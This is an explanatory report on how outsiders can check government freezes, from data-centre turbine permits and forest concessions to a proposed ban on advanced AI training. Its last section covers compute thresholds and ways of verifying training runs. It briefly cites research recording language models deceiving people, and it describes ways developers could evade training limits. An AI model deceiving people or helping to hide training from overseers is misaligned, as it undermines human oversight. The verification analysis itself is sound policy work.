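Campaigners appealed against the permit on 16 July 2025. Under the county's air code, the appeal suspended the permit until the pollution control board ruled, according to Tennessee Lookout. Yet Earthjustice's *60 day notice of intent to sue* says that permitted turbines were helping to power the site by the end of that summer. An outsider who checked only whether a permit existed would have missed that xAI might not yet be allowed to use it. According to the compilation, the board dismissed the appeal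 in December by six votes to one because xAI said it had removed the unpermitted turbines. The board never decided whether those turbines had needed permits.

### The same dispute in Mississippi

xAI had meanwhile begun to power a second data centre, Colossus 2, from a site in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line. Someone who compared the Memphis data centre only with Tennessee's permits would have found neither the turbines nor any record of them. Searching by company name could fail too, since a subsidiary called MZX Tech ran the power plant.

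Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no air permits because being mounted on trailers made them "temporary" and "mobile". They could run for up to 12 months, and the regulator later gave some of them another five months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

The number of turbines kept growing. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, counted 27 when it sued in April 2026. By July there were 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, and by October the lawsuit concerned 69. None of the 59 had a permit. Mississippi had issued a permit for 41 turbines in March, but it was for a separate set of permanent turbines, according to IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas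 Turbines*.

Reporters from Floodlight, a news organisation, flew a thermal drone over the Southaven site to see which turbines were running. The exhaust stacks looked like "giant burning candles", but the reporters still had several experts examine the footage to confirm that turbines were operating and how many, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. The experts included a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency.

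The dispute in court was again about the law, with xAI claiming that its turbines were exempt as mobile sources although the EPA had stated the opposite in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The US Justice Department joined the case and asked the judge to dismiss it, citing national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, writing that Congress had meant to let individuals sue even when governments declined to enforce the law. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department could end the lawsuit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

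On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. No court has yet found that xAI broke the law. The company said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

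On the two regulators' position, temporary turbines need no permit, so a freeze on new air permits would not stop them. Such a freeze would have blocked the 15 Memphis turbines that came with pollution controls but let the company keep bringing in trailer-mounted turbines that had none. An outsider who reported the trailers as a breach of the freeze would have been wrong, at least until a court rejected the exemption. A freeze on installing or running on-site generators, whether or not they needed a permit, would close this gap.

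### How many flagged sites are real breaches

The Memphis campaigners examined one site they already knew about. Someone checking a whole country has the same problem with false alarms as someone searching satellite images for hidden data centres, because most sites are lawful.

Suppose there are 1,000 active sites, of which 10 have no licence. A check flags 90% of the unlicensed sites but also 5% of the licensed ones. It therefore flags nine of the 10 unlicensed sites and about 50 of the 990 licensed ones. Only nine of the roughly 59 flagged sites, or about 15%, are unlicensed. A campaign group that published the whole list would wrongly accuse the operators of about 50 licensed sites.

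In general, the share of flagged sites that are real is

share = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of sites without a licence, d is the proportion of those that the check detects, and f is the proportion of licensed sites that it wrongly flags. In the example, this gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%.

Checking the flagged sites again would greatly increase the share that are real cases, to about 77%, if the second check is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes. It would keep 90% of the nine real cases, or 8.1 on average, but only 5% of the false ones, or about 2.5. However, the two checks together would miss nearly two of the 10 unlicensed sites, while the first check alone would miss one.

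It is hard to ensure that the mistakes are unrelated. Suppose half the false alarms are sites whose genuine licences are missing from the outsider's copy of the register. Buying new images and comparing them with the same register will flag all of those sites again. About 26 false alarms would then remain alongside the 8.1 real cases, which would make up only about 24% of the flagged sites.

A better second check is to ask the agency for the licence that covers each flagged site. This deals directly with gaps in the register, and 59 requests are manageable. But it also tells officials which sites are under suspicion, and a dishonest official could then backdate a licence, so the outsider should save a copy of the register before asking.

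Checking only a short list of likely cases also helps. Suppose an outsider checks the 30 projects with applications pending when New York's freeze began, and three of them have started work without a permit they needed. The same check would correctly flag 2.7 projects on average and wrongly flag 1.35, so about two-thirds of the flags would be correct after a single check.

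## What forest and land concession freezes have taught

Governments froze forest and farm concessions long before they froze data centres. A concession is a licence to log or farm a stated area of state land, often thousands of hectares. The Democratic Republic of Congo stopped granting logging concessions in 2002, Indonesia stopped licensing primary forest and peat in 2011, and Cambodia stopped granting farm concessions in 2012. Outsiders checked all three freezes and found licences that officials had signed after the cut-off, but showing that those licences broke the freeze was usually much harder.

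### Indonesia's changing map

In May 2011 Indonesia's president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, suspended new licences in primary forest and on peat for two years. Peat is waterlogged soil made of partly decayed plants, and it releases a lot of carbon when companies drain or burn it. The freeze was part of a $1 billion deal with Norway, according to CIFOR's *Indonesian Ministry releases revised moratorium map*. It exempted applicants whom the forestry minister had already approved in principle, extensions of existing licences, and some projects for energy, rice and sugar. Yudhoyono and his successor, Joko Widodo, extended the freeze several times, and Widodo made it permanent in 2019.

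Indonesia's forestry ministry published a map of the frozen area on 291 sheets, at a scale of 1:250,000, and offered a digital copy on request. One millimetre on the map is 250 metres on the ground, so an outsider could use it to locate a large plantation but not to settle a dispute about its exact boundary. A more serious gap, as WRI's *Indonesia’s Ambitious Forest Moratorium Moves Forward* pointed out, was that nobody had published the extent, location or status of existing and exempt permits, so outsiders could not see where officials had already issued licences. Forest Watch Indonesia later spent years in court trying to get the files for one kind of licence.

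The ministry revised the map every six months. The first revision, in November 2011, removed 4.8 million hectares of peat, nearly a third of the total, and added 1.2 million hectares of forest. Mongabay's *Indonesia grants exemption from logging moratorium for 3.6m ha of forest* (2011) cites an analysis by Daemeter Consulting, a forestry consultancy, which thought some of the changes were made because the first map had left out older licences. Removing land for that reason would be a correction, because the freeze never applied to it. But without a list of the older licences, outsiders could not tell corrections from exemptions granted to please industry.

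The second revision, in May 2012, was much smaller. The ministry removed 125,961 hectares of peat and put 33,716 back, leaving about 65.3 million hectares of the original 69.1 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt releases new forest moratorium map* (2012). The ministry's total was about 471,000 hectares below the one that the head of the government's forest-carbon task force had announced the same week. The forestry minister said that the other total included some farmland, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia's deforestation rate falls, says Ministry of Forestry* (2012). An outsider who compared one body's earlier total with the other's later one would have found a change in area that never happened.

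The 33,716 hectares were in the Tripa peat swamp in Aceh, where outsiders had caught a breach. In August 2011, three months into the freeze, Aceh's governor licensed a palm oil company to plant part of the swamp. The blog Boiling Spot (2011) compared the May and November editions of map sheet 0519. The May sheet showed the concession as protected land, but the November sheet did not, and it also left out other protected areas. Hadi Daryanto, the ministry's secretary general, called the permit "clearly a violation" and said that taking the land off the map afterwards was another. Aceh's next governor revoked the permit in September 2012.

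This check needed only two dated copies of a public map and the date of one permit. The case was also unusually easy to win, because a local government had issued the permit and the national ministry had no reason to defend it.

Officials could also open protected forest to loggers in less obvious ways, such as reclassifying it. In June 2011 the campaign group Greenomics-Indonesia alleged that a ministry decree had reclassified 81,490 hectares of mapped primary forest as production forest, according to Mongabay's *Is the Ministry of Forestry undermining Indonesia's logging moratorium* (2011). The decree did not necessarily break the freeze, because reclassifying land does not license it, but it removed one obstacle to a later licence.

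Companies also asked the ministry to change the map. awasMIFEE's *Oil Palm Companies Redraw Indonesia’s Forest Permit Moratorium Map* describes four companies in Papua that held location permits from the local government but could not get state forest land. In November 2013 they wrote to the forestry department that the land was all secondary forest (forest that people had already disturbed). Within weeks the department took the land off the map. If the companies were right, the change was lawful. An outsider could test their claim by looking for logging roads in older satellite images.

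### Two overlays that prove less than they seem to

Campaigners also compared the map with satellite detections of fire. In a statement published by Greenpeace, the group Kaoem Telapak reported that satellites had detected 69,044 hotspots across Indonesia in 2015, of which 21,552, or about 31%, were inside the frozen area. The frozen area was about a third of Indonesia's land, so fires were about as common inside it as outside. Fires should be much rarer in primary forest and wet peat, so the figure suggests that the land was poorly protected. It doesn't show whether officials had issued licences there, because fires also occur on unlicensed land.

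In the other overlay, Greenpeace Indonesia found five million hectares of forest missing from the map. The ministry had left this forest unprotected because its status was unclear or it overlapped with existing concessions. Eco-Business' *Indonesia may have lost 5m hectares of forest cover since moratorium* reported it as forest that the country might have lost, though forest outside the frozen area may still be standing.

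### Keeping a freeze and reducing clearing

The amount of forest lost can't show whether a government has kept its promise to freeze licences. Forest can keep disappearing even when officials fully observe the freeze, because companies with older licences clear their land and farmers clear more without any licence. Clearing can also fall while officials are secretly signing licences, for instance because the price of palm oil has dropped. Economists have used forest loss for a different purpose, to estimate how much difference the freeze made.

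In a 2015 paper in PNAS, Jonah Busch and colleagues studied the decade before the Indonesian freeze. Using yearly data on deforestation, licences and potential farm income, they estimated that granting a concession raised the rate of clearing on a site by 17–127% for oil palm, 44–129% for timber plantations and 3–11% for logging. They also estimated that if the freeze had been in place from 2000 to 2010, emissions from deforestation would have been 2.8–7.2% lower, or 2.5–6.4% lower if some of the clearing had moved elsewhere.

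The estimated effect is small even though the calculation assumes officials issue no licences in the frozen area. New concessions accounted for only 15% of emissions from deforestation and peat. Existing concessions produced another 21%, and 59% came from land outside both concessions and protected areas.

In a 2022 paper in the same journal, Ben Groom, Charles Palmer and Lorenzo Sileci measured the freeze's actual effect from 2011 to 2018. They matched forest inside the frozen area with similar forest outside it and compared how the two changed after the freeze began, using a further comparison to remove unrelated trends. On dry land, forest inside the frozen area kept at most 0.65% more cover on average, which still avoided 68 to 87 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. They found no effect for forest on peat.

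The lack of an effect on peat is surprising, because peat had seemed to gain the most. *Indonesia's Moratorium on New Forest Concessions* (2019), a Union of Concerned Scientists review written with Greenpeace and the World Resources Institute, concluded that the freeze gave peatland significant additional protection. That conclusion was about legal protection. Fires, drainage and older licences could all have damaged peat without anyone breaking the freeze, so the lack of an effect is not evidence of secret licences.

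The choice of map can also bias a study of a freeze's effect. If an analyst uses a late edition, land that the ministry released and companies then cleared will count as outside the freeze, and the freeze will look more effective than it was. The first edition avoids this, but it also counts land that officials had included by mistake.

### Cambodia and its unpublished exemptions

On 7 May 2012 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, "provisionally" suspended economic land concessions, long leases of state land to agricultural companies. The order also told officials to review existing concessions and take back land from companies that had broken their contracts. But its fourth point let a concession go ahead if the government had agreed to it in principle before that date, according to the text in *Land Situation in Cambodia 2013* (2014), a report by the Cambodian human rights group ADHOC.

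After Cambodia froze new land concessions, outsiders found new grants within weeks by reading the Royal Gazette, which publishes official decrees. Reuters' *Cambodia approves land concessions, despite ban* (2012) reported that Prime Minister Hun Sen had signed 12 sub-decrees on 7 and 12 June, which granted companies 44,052 hectares and privatised another 35,461 hectares in wildlife sanctuaries and a national park. By early October the rights group ADHOC had collected sub-decrees for 32 concessions covering 208,000 hectares, 19 of them in protected areas, according to The Cambodia Daily's *32 Land Concessions Approved Since Moratorium*.

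The government did not dispute the signatures, but said that all the companies had applied before the freeze and that environmental studies alone took five or six months. Hun Sen accused two newspapers of misunderstanding his order and demanded corrections, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *PM defends economic land concession signings*. In the same article, the rights group LICADHO said the exemption was "so big it swallows the ban itself" and asked how many more concessions were coming, which the agriculture minister said he didn't know.

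Hun Sen's defence may have been true, since a company that had agreement in principle in April could easily have still been waiting for its sub-decree in September. But he published no list of these agreements, and ADHOC concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the concessions had already been under consideration in May. Outsiders could prove that he had signed concessions after the cut-off, but not that he had broken the freeze. A dated list of the exempt applications would have shown whether he had broken it.

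Outsiders disagreed on the number of concessions for the period after the order. A study based on the gazette counted 15, ADHOC counted at least 33, and Open Development Cambodia had data on 38. They may have counted different things. A sub-decree turns public land into land that the state can lease, but the company must still sign a contract with a ministry before it starts work, so a project can appear in one count and not in another.

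All the counts show that grants of economic land concessions slowed sharply. ADHOC found no new ones in 2013, and Open Development Cambodia found two. Meanwhile, the government granted far more land as social land concessions, which are meant for poor families. It issued 485 of these in 2013, covering about 627,000 hectares, compared with 38 covering about 101,000 hectares in 2012. Of the 485, 159 were issued in June, the month before a national election. ADHOC could not establish whether the land had reached the families or whether some of the concessions existed only on paper. Social concessions were lawful under the freeze, so an outsider who watched only economic concessions would have missed most of the land granted.

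### How LICADHO built its own register

In March 2015 LICADHO (2015) published a dataset of land concessions it had spent five years compiling. The agriculture ministry had published an incomplete list of companies, and the environment ministry had given only the number of companies and the total area. Neither had published exact locations. LICADHO took details from concession documents and field surveys, and offers the boundaries in formats that mapping software can read. It warns that the data are incomplete and may contain errors. LICADHO's *Interactive Map* shows only the concessions it can reliably locate and date, so an area that looks empty on the map may still contain a concession.

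*Disclosing recent territory-lift and rural development contributions of Cambodian large-scale land acquisitions* (Peeters, 2015) compares the competing totals for the area under concession. The agriculture ministry's list covered 1.2 million hectares, Open Development Cambodia's 1.5 million, LICADHO's 2.1 million and ADHOC's 2.7 million. Part of the difference came from the standard of proof. Open Development Cambodia counted a concession only if official documents gave the company, purpose, location, and coordinates or a map. That standard makes a wrongful accusation less likely but misses concessions whose documents never became public.

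Peeters cross-checked several of these lists and added his own field data, which gave 280 economic concessions covering 2.3 million hectares. Small concessions still seemed to be missing. The combined list contained none below 1,000 hectares from the years before 2008, when provincial governors could grant them. A register of American data centres compiled from state files would have a similar gap where counties issue the permits.

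Open Development Cambodia names LICADHO's earlier work among its sources, so their lists of concessions are too closely linked for an outsider to estimate from the overlap how many are missing from both.

### The concession that moved

In January 2023, after a long period of monitoring, LICADHO published documents showing that the government had approved another concession ten months earlier. LICADHO's *New Economic Land Concession Leads to Conflict, Raises Questions* (2023) calls it the first known since 2014, when officials approved several that they said predated the freeze. In a letter dated 11 March 2022, the Council of Ministers gave a company called Horizon 9,788 hectares in Stung Treng province, allowed it to transfer the land to a second company, T.S.M.W, and told the agriculture ministry to start creating a concession with a 50-year lease. The ministry's papers from six days later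 put the area at 5,602 hectares.

The villagers had learned of the project only when work began. Satellite images then confirmed that work had started on the concession. *Government approves new economic land concession despite moratorium, conflict ensues* (Brook and Sorn, 2023) includes a Sentinel-2 image from 15 January that shows clearing inside the concession.

A ministry spokesperson said that this was not a new concession and that the freeze was still in effect. Horizon had received land in another province, Kratie, in 2010, but the government had given it back to local people in 2014 and was now compensating the company, according to VOD's *Conflict-Ridden Land Concession Moved to New Forest Area*. This history seems to be accurate, but the spokesperson's conclusion doesn't follow from it. LICADHO was right to treat the concession as a breach, because the lease, the forest and the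 company that would use it were all new. The order exempted concessions the government had agreed to before May 2012, and nobody claims that it had agreed to this land in Stung Treng by then.

AFP's *'Doom for forests'* reports that the group has since identified other grants, including one in a national park, that officials call long-term leases. Hun Sen has nevertheless maintained that the state has given companies no economic concessions since 2012 and will give none in future, according to *No More Land Concessions for Private Sector, Says Acting Head of State*, a report by the state news agency AKP. If the freeze covers only licences with a particular name, he could be technically correct about the leases, but not about Stung Treng, where the ministry's own documents refer to an economic land concession.

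### Congo's legal review

The Congolese freeze began on 14 May 2002, when the minister signed *Arrêté ministériel portant suspension de l'octroi des allocations forestières* (Ministère des Affaires foncières, Environnement et Tourisme, 2002), which suspended the grant of logging areas. Officials kept signing titles anyway, and by 2006 campaigners had counted more than 100 issued after that date. Some were swaps or relocations of older titles, so the dispute resembled the later one over Horizon's land.

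The government then set up a commission of several ministries to decide which old titles could become concessions under a new forest law. The commission had 156 titles to examine and accepted 46 in October 2008. The independent observer, WRI-Agreco, attested to the commission's work in its *Rapport de l'Observateur Indépendant sur les travaux de la Commission Interministérielle* (2008), but expressly excluded the appeals. Appeals had raised the number of accepted titles to 65 by January 2009, so its attestation does not cover the additional 19.

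According to the forest monitor REM, some titles that had failed the review had still not been cancelled in 2011, and officials had allocated others outside the procedure. This made it hard for an outsider who found loggers working on such a site to tell whether they had a licence. In February 2018 the environment minister also reinstated three concessions, covering about 650,000 hectares, that a predecessor had cancelled in 2016.

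### Auditing six ministers

The strongest evidence against the Congolese government came from its own Inspectorate General of Finance. An audit the inspectorate completed in May 2021 found that six successive ministers had illegally allocated at least 18 logging concessions, according to Climate Home News' *DR Congo audit exposes ‘lawless’ logging sector, implicating six former ministers*. These allocations may not all have broken the freeze. Mongabay's *DRC logging contracts suspended as audit uncovers serious violations* (2022) reports more than a dozen breaches of the freeze, as well as repeated breaches of the forest code.

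Even state auditors could locate only 45 logging companies, because most of the addresses on file were wrong or didn't exist. Some companies also contested the audit. Greenpeace later put the number of illegal contracts at 24. The audit's count is probably a minimum.

The government published the audit only in spring 2022, almost a year after the auditors had finished. Publication would probably have taken longer without pressure from donors. They had pledged $500 million for Congo's forests under an agreement that made publication by the end of 2021 the first milestone. But the agreement also allowed the government to lift the freeze from 2023 if it met certain conditions, and the donors had signed it before the audit came out.

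Environment minister Eve Bazaiba responded by suspending some contracts and creating a commission to re-examine all of them. Her order of 5 April covered only about a third of the illegal titles in the audit, according to Greenpeace. The commission had to list every concession, check its legality, and propose suspensions, cancellations and prosecutions, according to MEDD's *Draft 1 du rapport de la 2eme etape de la Commission Ministerielle* (2023). Rainforest Foundation UK, a campaign group, hosts this draft under a file name that includes a label marking it as doctored. The label doesn't show who altered the document or how, but it is a good reason to compare any leaked list of licences with a second copy.

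It is unclear whether Congo's 2002 freeze still stands. In August 2026 the environment minister, Marie Nyange, described work on finalising a forest policy and the forest code, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). *DRC Adopts First National Forest Policy with New Protections for Community Rights* (Chatterton, 2026) reports that the government adopted the policy, the country's first, in September. Anyone who finds a new logging contract in Congo would need to establish which rules now apply before calling it a breach.

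### Monitors whom the government lets in

Some forest countries have given an outside organisation an official mandate to check loggers and the officials who police them. A mandated monitor can read files and enter concessions that are closed to ordinary campaigners, but it depends on the government for access and usually on foreign donors for money.

REM, a British non-profit, held this role in Congo from about 2011. According to its *Analyse de la législation forestière de la RDC* (2011), REM worked with the environment ministry and was paid by the European Commission. Its teams needed permission for each official field mission. For one in October 2011, REM cites a numbered order from the minister authorising an inspection of logging in a single province.

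Those orders limited what the monitor could find. REM complained that they left out several legally required checks, including whether companies were staying inside their boundaries. The omissions were partly due to a lack of usable maps. So even with a right of entry, REM could not make a comparison that an outsider could have made remotely with a satellite image and a good boundary file.

Mandates also commonly give officials a say before publication, often through a committee that reviews each report. This need not suppress criticism. In a feasibility study for forest monitoring in Congo, the British campaign group Global Witness described the sector as anarchic and said that officials themselves did not know the forest law, and a committee created by the government still validated the full report. Delay is the greater risk, since a six-month review can outlast a short freeze.

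A government can also dismiss its monitor. The same group became Cambodia's official forest monitor in 1999, but the government ended its mandate in 2003 after a public dispute and hired a commercial inspection company instead. A monitor for a compute freeze would be safer with a fixed term, funding that the licensing agency can't withhold, and a right to publish after a set number of days even if officials haven't replied.

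Monitoring can improve the records that other outsiders use. REM noted in 2013 that a new Congolese government had published the first signed concession contracts and cancelled some small-scale logging permits that companies should not have held. REM didn't show that its reports had caused these changes, but published contracts remain useful after a monitor has left.

### Brazil's bill on satellite evidence

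Outsiders who report a breach need an authority that can act on their findings. Since 2016 IBAMA, Brazil's federal environmental agency, has used satellite images to impose embargoes, which forbid the commercial use of illegally cleared land. It has 750 inspectors for the whole country, according to Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026). One campaigner quoted in the article credits the embargoes with record falls in deforestation, though other policies changed in the same years.

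A bill now in Brazil's Congress would stop environmental agencies from imposing such penalties on satellite evidence alone. Officials would first have to confirm the clearing on the ground. An IBAMA director said this could jeopardise about 70% of the agency's actions in the Amazon, according to Mongabay's *Brazil Congress passes bill to bar use of Amazon deforestation satellite tool* (2026). The environment ministry also fears for the safety of inspectors, who would have to travel to places they can now check remotely.

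Supporters argue that farmers have a right to defend themselves before they lose the use of their land. They have a point, because an image can show that trees have gone, but neither an image nor a field visit can show whether the owner had permission to fell them. It would make more sense to impose the embargo and lift it quickly if the owner produces a valid authorisation. This wouldn't work on seized public land, where there may be no known owner to ask, but the agency also has less reason to wait there.

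The lower house of Congress passed the bill on 20 May 2026. Mongabay reported that Congress had passed it, but the Senate and the president still had to approve it, according to Noticias Ambientales' *Brazil*, and it does not appear to have become law. The bill would restrict government agencies and leave journalists and campaign groups free to use images. But their findings would be much less useful if the agency had to send someone to look before acting on them.

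### How data centres differ

The worst problem for outsiders checking Cambodia's freeze was that nobody outside the government knew which companies had agreements in principle, so Hun Sen could defend new concessions as exempt. Outsiders can avoid this problem with data centres because there are few of them. New York's exempt projects can only come from the 30 applications that were pending when its freeze began, so a journalist could ask about all of them in a single request.

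The effect of a freeze is much harder to measure when it covers few projects. Economists could compare many patches of Indonesian forest inside and outside the frozen area. A state with 30 projects offers no such comparison, and if three of them moved across the border for cheaper electricity, their departure would look like an effect of the freeze.

A secret or backdated licence is worth less to a data centre developer than to a logger. A logger with a doubtful title can sell timber within months, so it may not matter much if officials cancel the title two years later. A data centre that costs billions of dollars has to run for years to earn the money back, and its lenders will normally want to see valid permits. But officials will be reluctant to close a data centre once it is built, so outsiders have more influence before construction than after.

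Most large data centres also need the grid, which gives outsiders records that don't exist for remote forests. A utility knows the locations and billing details of its largest customers, whereas Congo's auditors couldn't find most of the logging companies at their registered addresses.

Cambodian officials stopped issuing one kind of land concession and issued social concessions, compensation and long-term leases instead. Renaming approvals in this way would work as well for data centres. An outsider checking a compute freeze should therefore ask for every approval connected with a site, including amendments, replacements and temporary permissions, not only the type of permit the government has frozen.

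When a company clears forest, a satellite photographs the damage that the freeze was meant to prevent. But if the government's main concern is an AI model being trained in a data hall, a photograph of the building won't show the model.

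## Checking a freeze on training licences

A company can train a new AI model in a data centre that it finished, licensed and connected to the grid years ago. Outsiders checking a freeze on training licences would therefore lack most of the evidence that building sites provide. The main proposal for such a freeze in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026.

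### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). After that, a developer would have to submit a plan to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing the model. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. That authorisation would be a training licence, and the pause would work as a freeze because nobody could get a licence until the rules existed.

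What an outsider could check depends on how the law defines the forbidden models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar by describing AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. Nobody can apply either definition until the model exists and someone has tested it. The developer may not know in advance what a training run will produce, so a company could break the ban before even its own staff could tell.

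The bill also bans certain "precursor" capabilities, which Roll Call lists as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Outsiders could test a released model for some of these. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, had already recorded several models deceiving people in experiments. But one deceptive answer would hardly settle whether a model met a legal definition, and outsiders can't test a model that its developer hasn't released.

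The pause would be easier to check if it applied to training runs above a fixed number of operations, because a developer has to plan the size of a run before starting it. Tom's Guide reports only that the restrictions cover advanced systems that meet certain technical requirements. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

The department could monitor advanced AI at every stage, inspect powerful models before their release, and order a developer to disconnect a model from the internet, modify it or disable it. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, as could some people with no connection to a company. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its intellectual property.

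These powers would do little to help anyone outside the department check a freeze. The sponsors' announcement mentions no duty to publish a list of development plans, authorisations or refusals. Without such a list, a journalist who learned of a training run could not tell whether the department had secretly authorised it, for instance for the armed forces. A useful list would give the developer, the date of approval, the maximum number of operations and the data centres where the training may take place.

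The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Tom's Guide describes it as still in committee. Like the data centre bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Existing lists of developers and models

Laws in New York and the European Union already produce lists, although neither requires a licence to train a model. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

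A list of developers shows an outsider whom to watch and question, but not what they are doing, since a company stays on the list whether or not it is training models. If New York froze training, the list would look the same even if companies broke the freeze. A well-funded new company with little revenue might not be on it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of these models. An outsider could compare the list with the models that companies have released. Epoch AI estimates the size of training runs from published details of chips and training time, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold. An outsider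 could ask the Commission about any model that Epoch counted but the Commission's list omits.

But the EU list would not show when a company trained a model. Developers must record the training time and the number of operations in technical documents, which they give to the Commission's AI Office on request but don't have to publish. A model that first appears on the list in October may have finished training in May, before a July cut-off. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research might never appear on the list.

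Hashes could help show whether a model was finished before the freeze. If every developer had to deposit a hash of each finished model on the cut-off date, a developer could later prove that a particular model already existed then. A developer that released a model with no matching hash during the freeze would need a licence or an explanation. The explanation might be innocent, because even a small lawful adjustment to an old model would change its hash.

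### A 29-day training run

The time a training run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

A chip's speed is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

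The assumed speed is roughly that of an H100 at the number precision that has long been standard in training. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 122 megawatts of IT power, using Epoch's multiplier of 1.74. The 99 data centres on Epoch's map average about 159 megawatts. Many existing sites could therefore complete such a run in a month, or twelve during a one-year freeze on new buildings.

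Satellite images would show the same roofs and chillers before, during and after a training run. Electricity records wouldn't help much either. A company with 100,000 expensive chips keeps them busy, so the site was probably already using nearly as much power to answer customers' questions. A developer can also rent chips from a cloud company, in which case the data centre doesn't have the developer's name on it.

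A company could try to stay under a limit of 10^26 operations by training in stages. If the law counted each run separately, five runs of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, each continuing from the last, would total 1.25 × 10^26 without any single run reaching the limit. The EU and New York close this gap by counting all the computation that goes into a model, but an outsider would need the developer's records of every stage to check the total.

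A limit on operations also weakens as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At eight months, it would halve three times in two years, so a run of about 1.25 × 10^25 operations could match what once took 10^26. An outsider might therefore see a much better model appear during a freeze even though its developer had stayed within the limit.

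### Dating a model by what it knows

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can look for signs that it was trained during the freeze by asking it about recent events. Developers train language models on text collected up to some date, and a model that has learned nothing since then can't describe later events. Suppose a freeze begins on 1 March, and in September a developer releases a model that it says finished training in February. If the model correctly answers detailed questions about events in June with web search switched off, some of its training must have happened after the freeze began.

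This is one of the few tests of training that need no permission. It shows when some training took place, but not how much. A developer could lawfully have given an old model a small update with recent news, using far fewer operations than the limit. The outsider would also need to rule out that the company's software was adding recent information to each question unseen, which is easier with a model that people can download and run themselves.

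A model's failure to answer questions about June's events would prove even less. *Dated Data* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that models' actual knowledge cutoffs are often earlier than the dates their developers state, partly because newly collected web pages contain a lot of old text. A company could also deliberately train a new model on old data.

The test can't be used on a model that nobody outside the company can reach. Unlike China's game publishers, who needed a public release to earn money, an AI developer can profit from an unreleased model by having it write software or do research. A breach could therefore continue for months before outsiders had a model to test.

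### Declared chips and the thresholds in a draft treaty

Researchers who study how states could verify an AI agreement have mostly concluded that someone needs closer access to the chips. Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by the access they need. Some need no cooperation from the suspected country, some need its approval, and some work only if there are rules about the chips themselves.

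The least intrusive check is a declaration, in which every owner of more than a few AI chips would report how many it had, of what type and where. Checkers could compare the declared total with manufacturers' sales, though trade records have gaps. Publishing the totals for each site would let outsiders work out the largest training run the site could complete in a given time, but not whether anyone had carried out such a run.

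The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts from declarations like these. MIRI is a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and post-training, the further training that turns a general text-predicting model into a useful assistant or agent, at 10^23. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before starting them.

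The training-time formula helps explain why the draft also restricts groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. They could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 in 18 days. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 in about seven hours. No outside method described so far could catch a breach that short, so the treaty depends on moving nearly all the chips to places where inspectors can monitor them continuously.

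### Inspecting a sample of chips

An inspector who can enter a data centre can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. To find out what the chips have been doing, the inspector needs records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the software built into each chip occasionally save a trace of the model it is working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the declared runs account for the traces they found.

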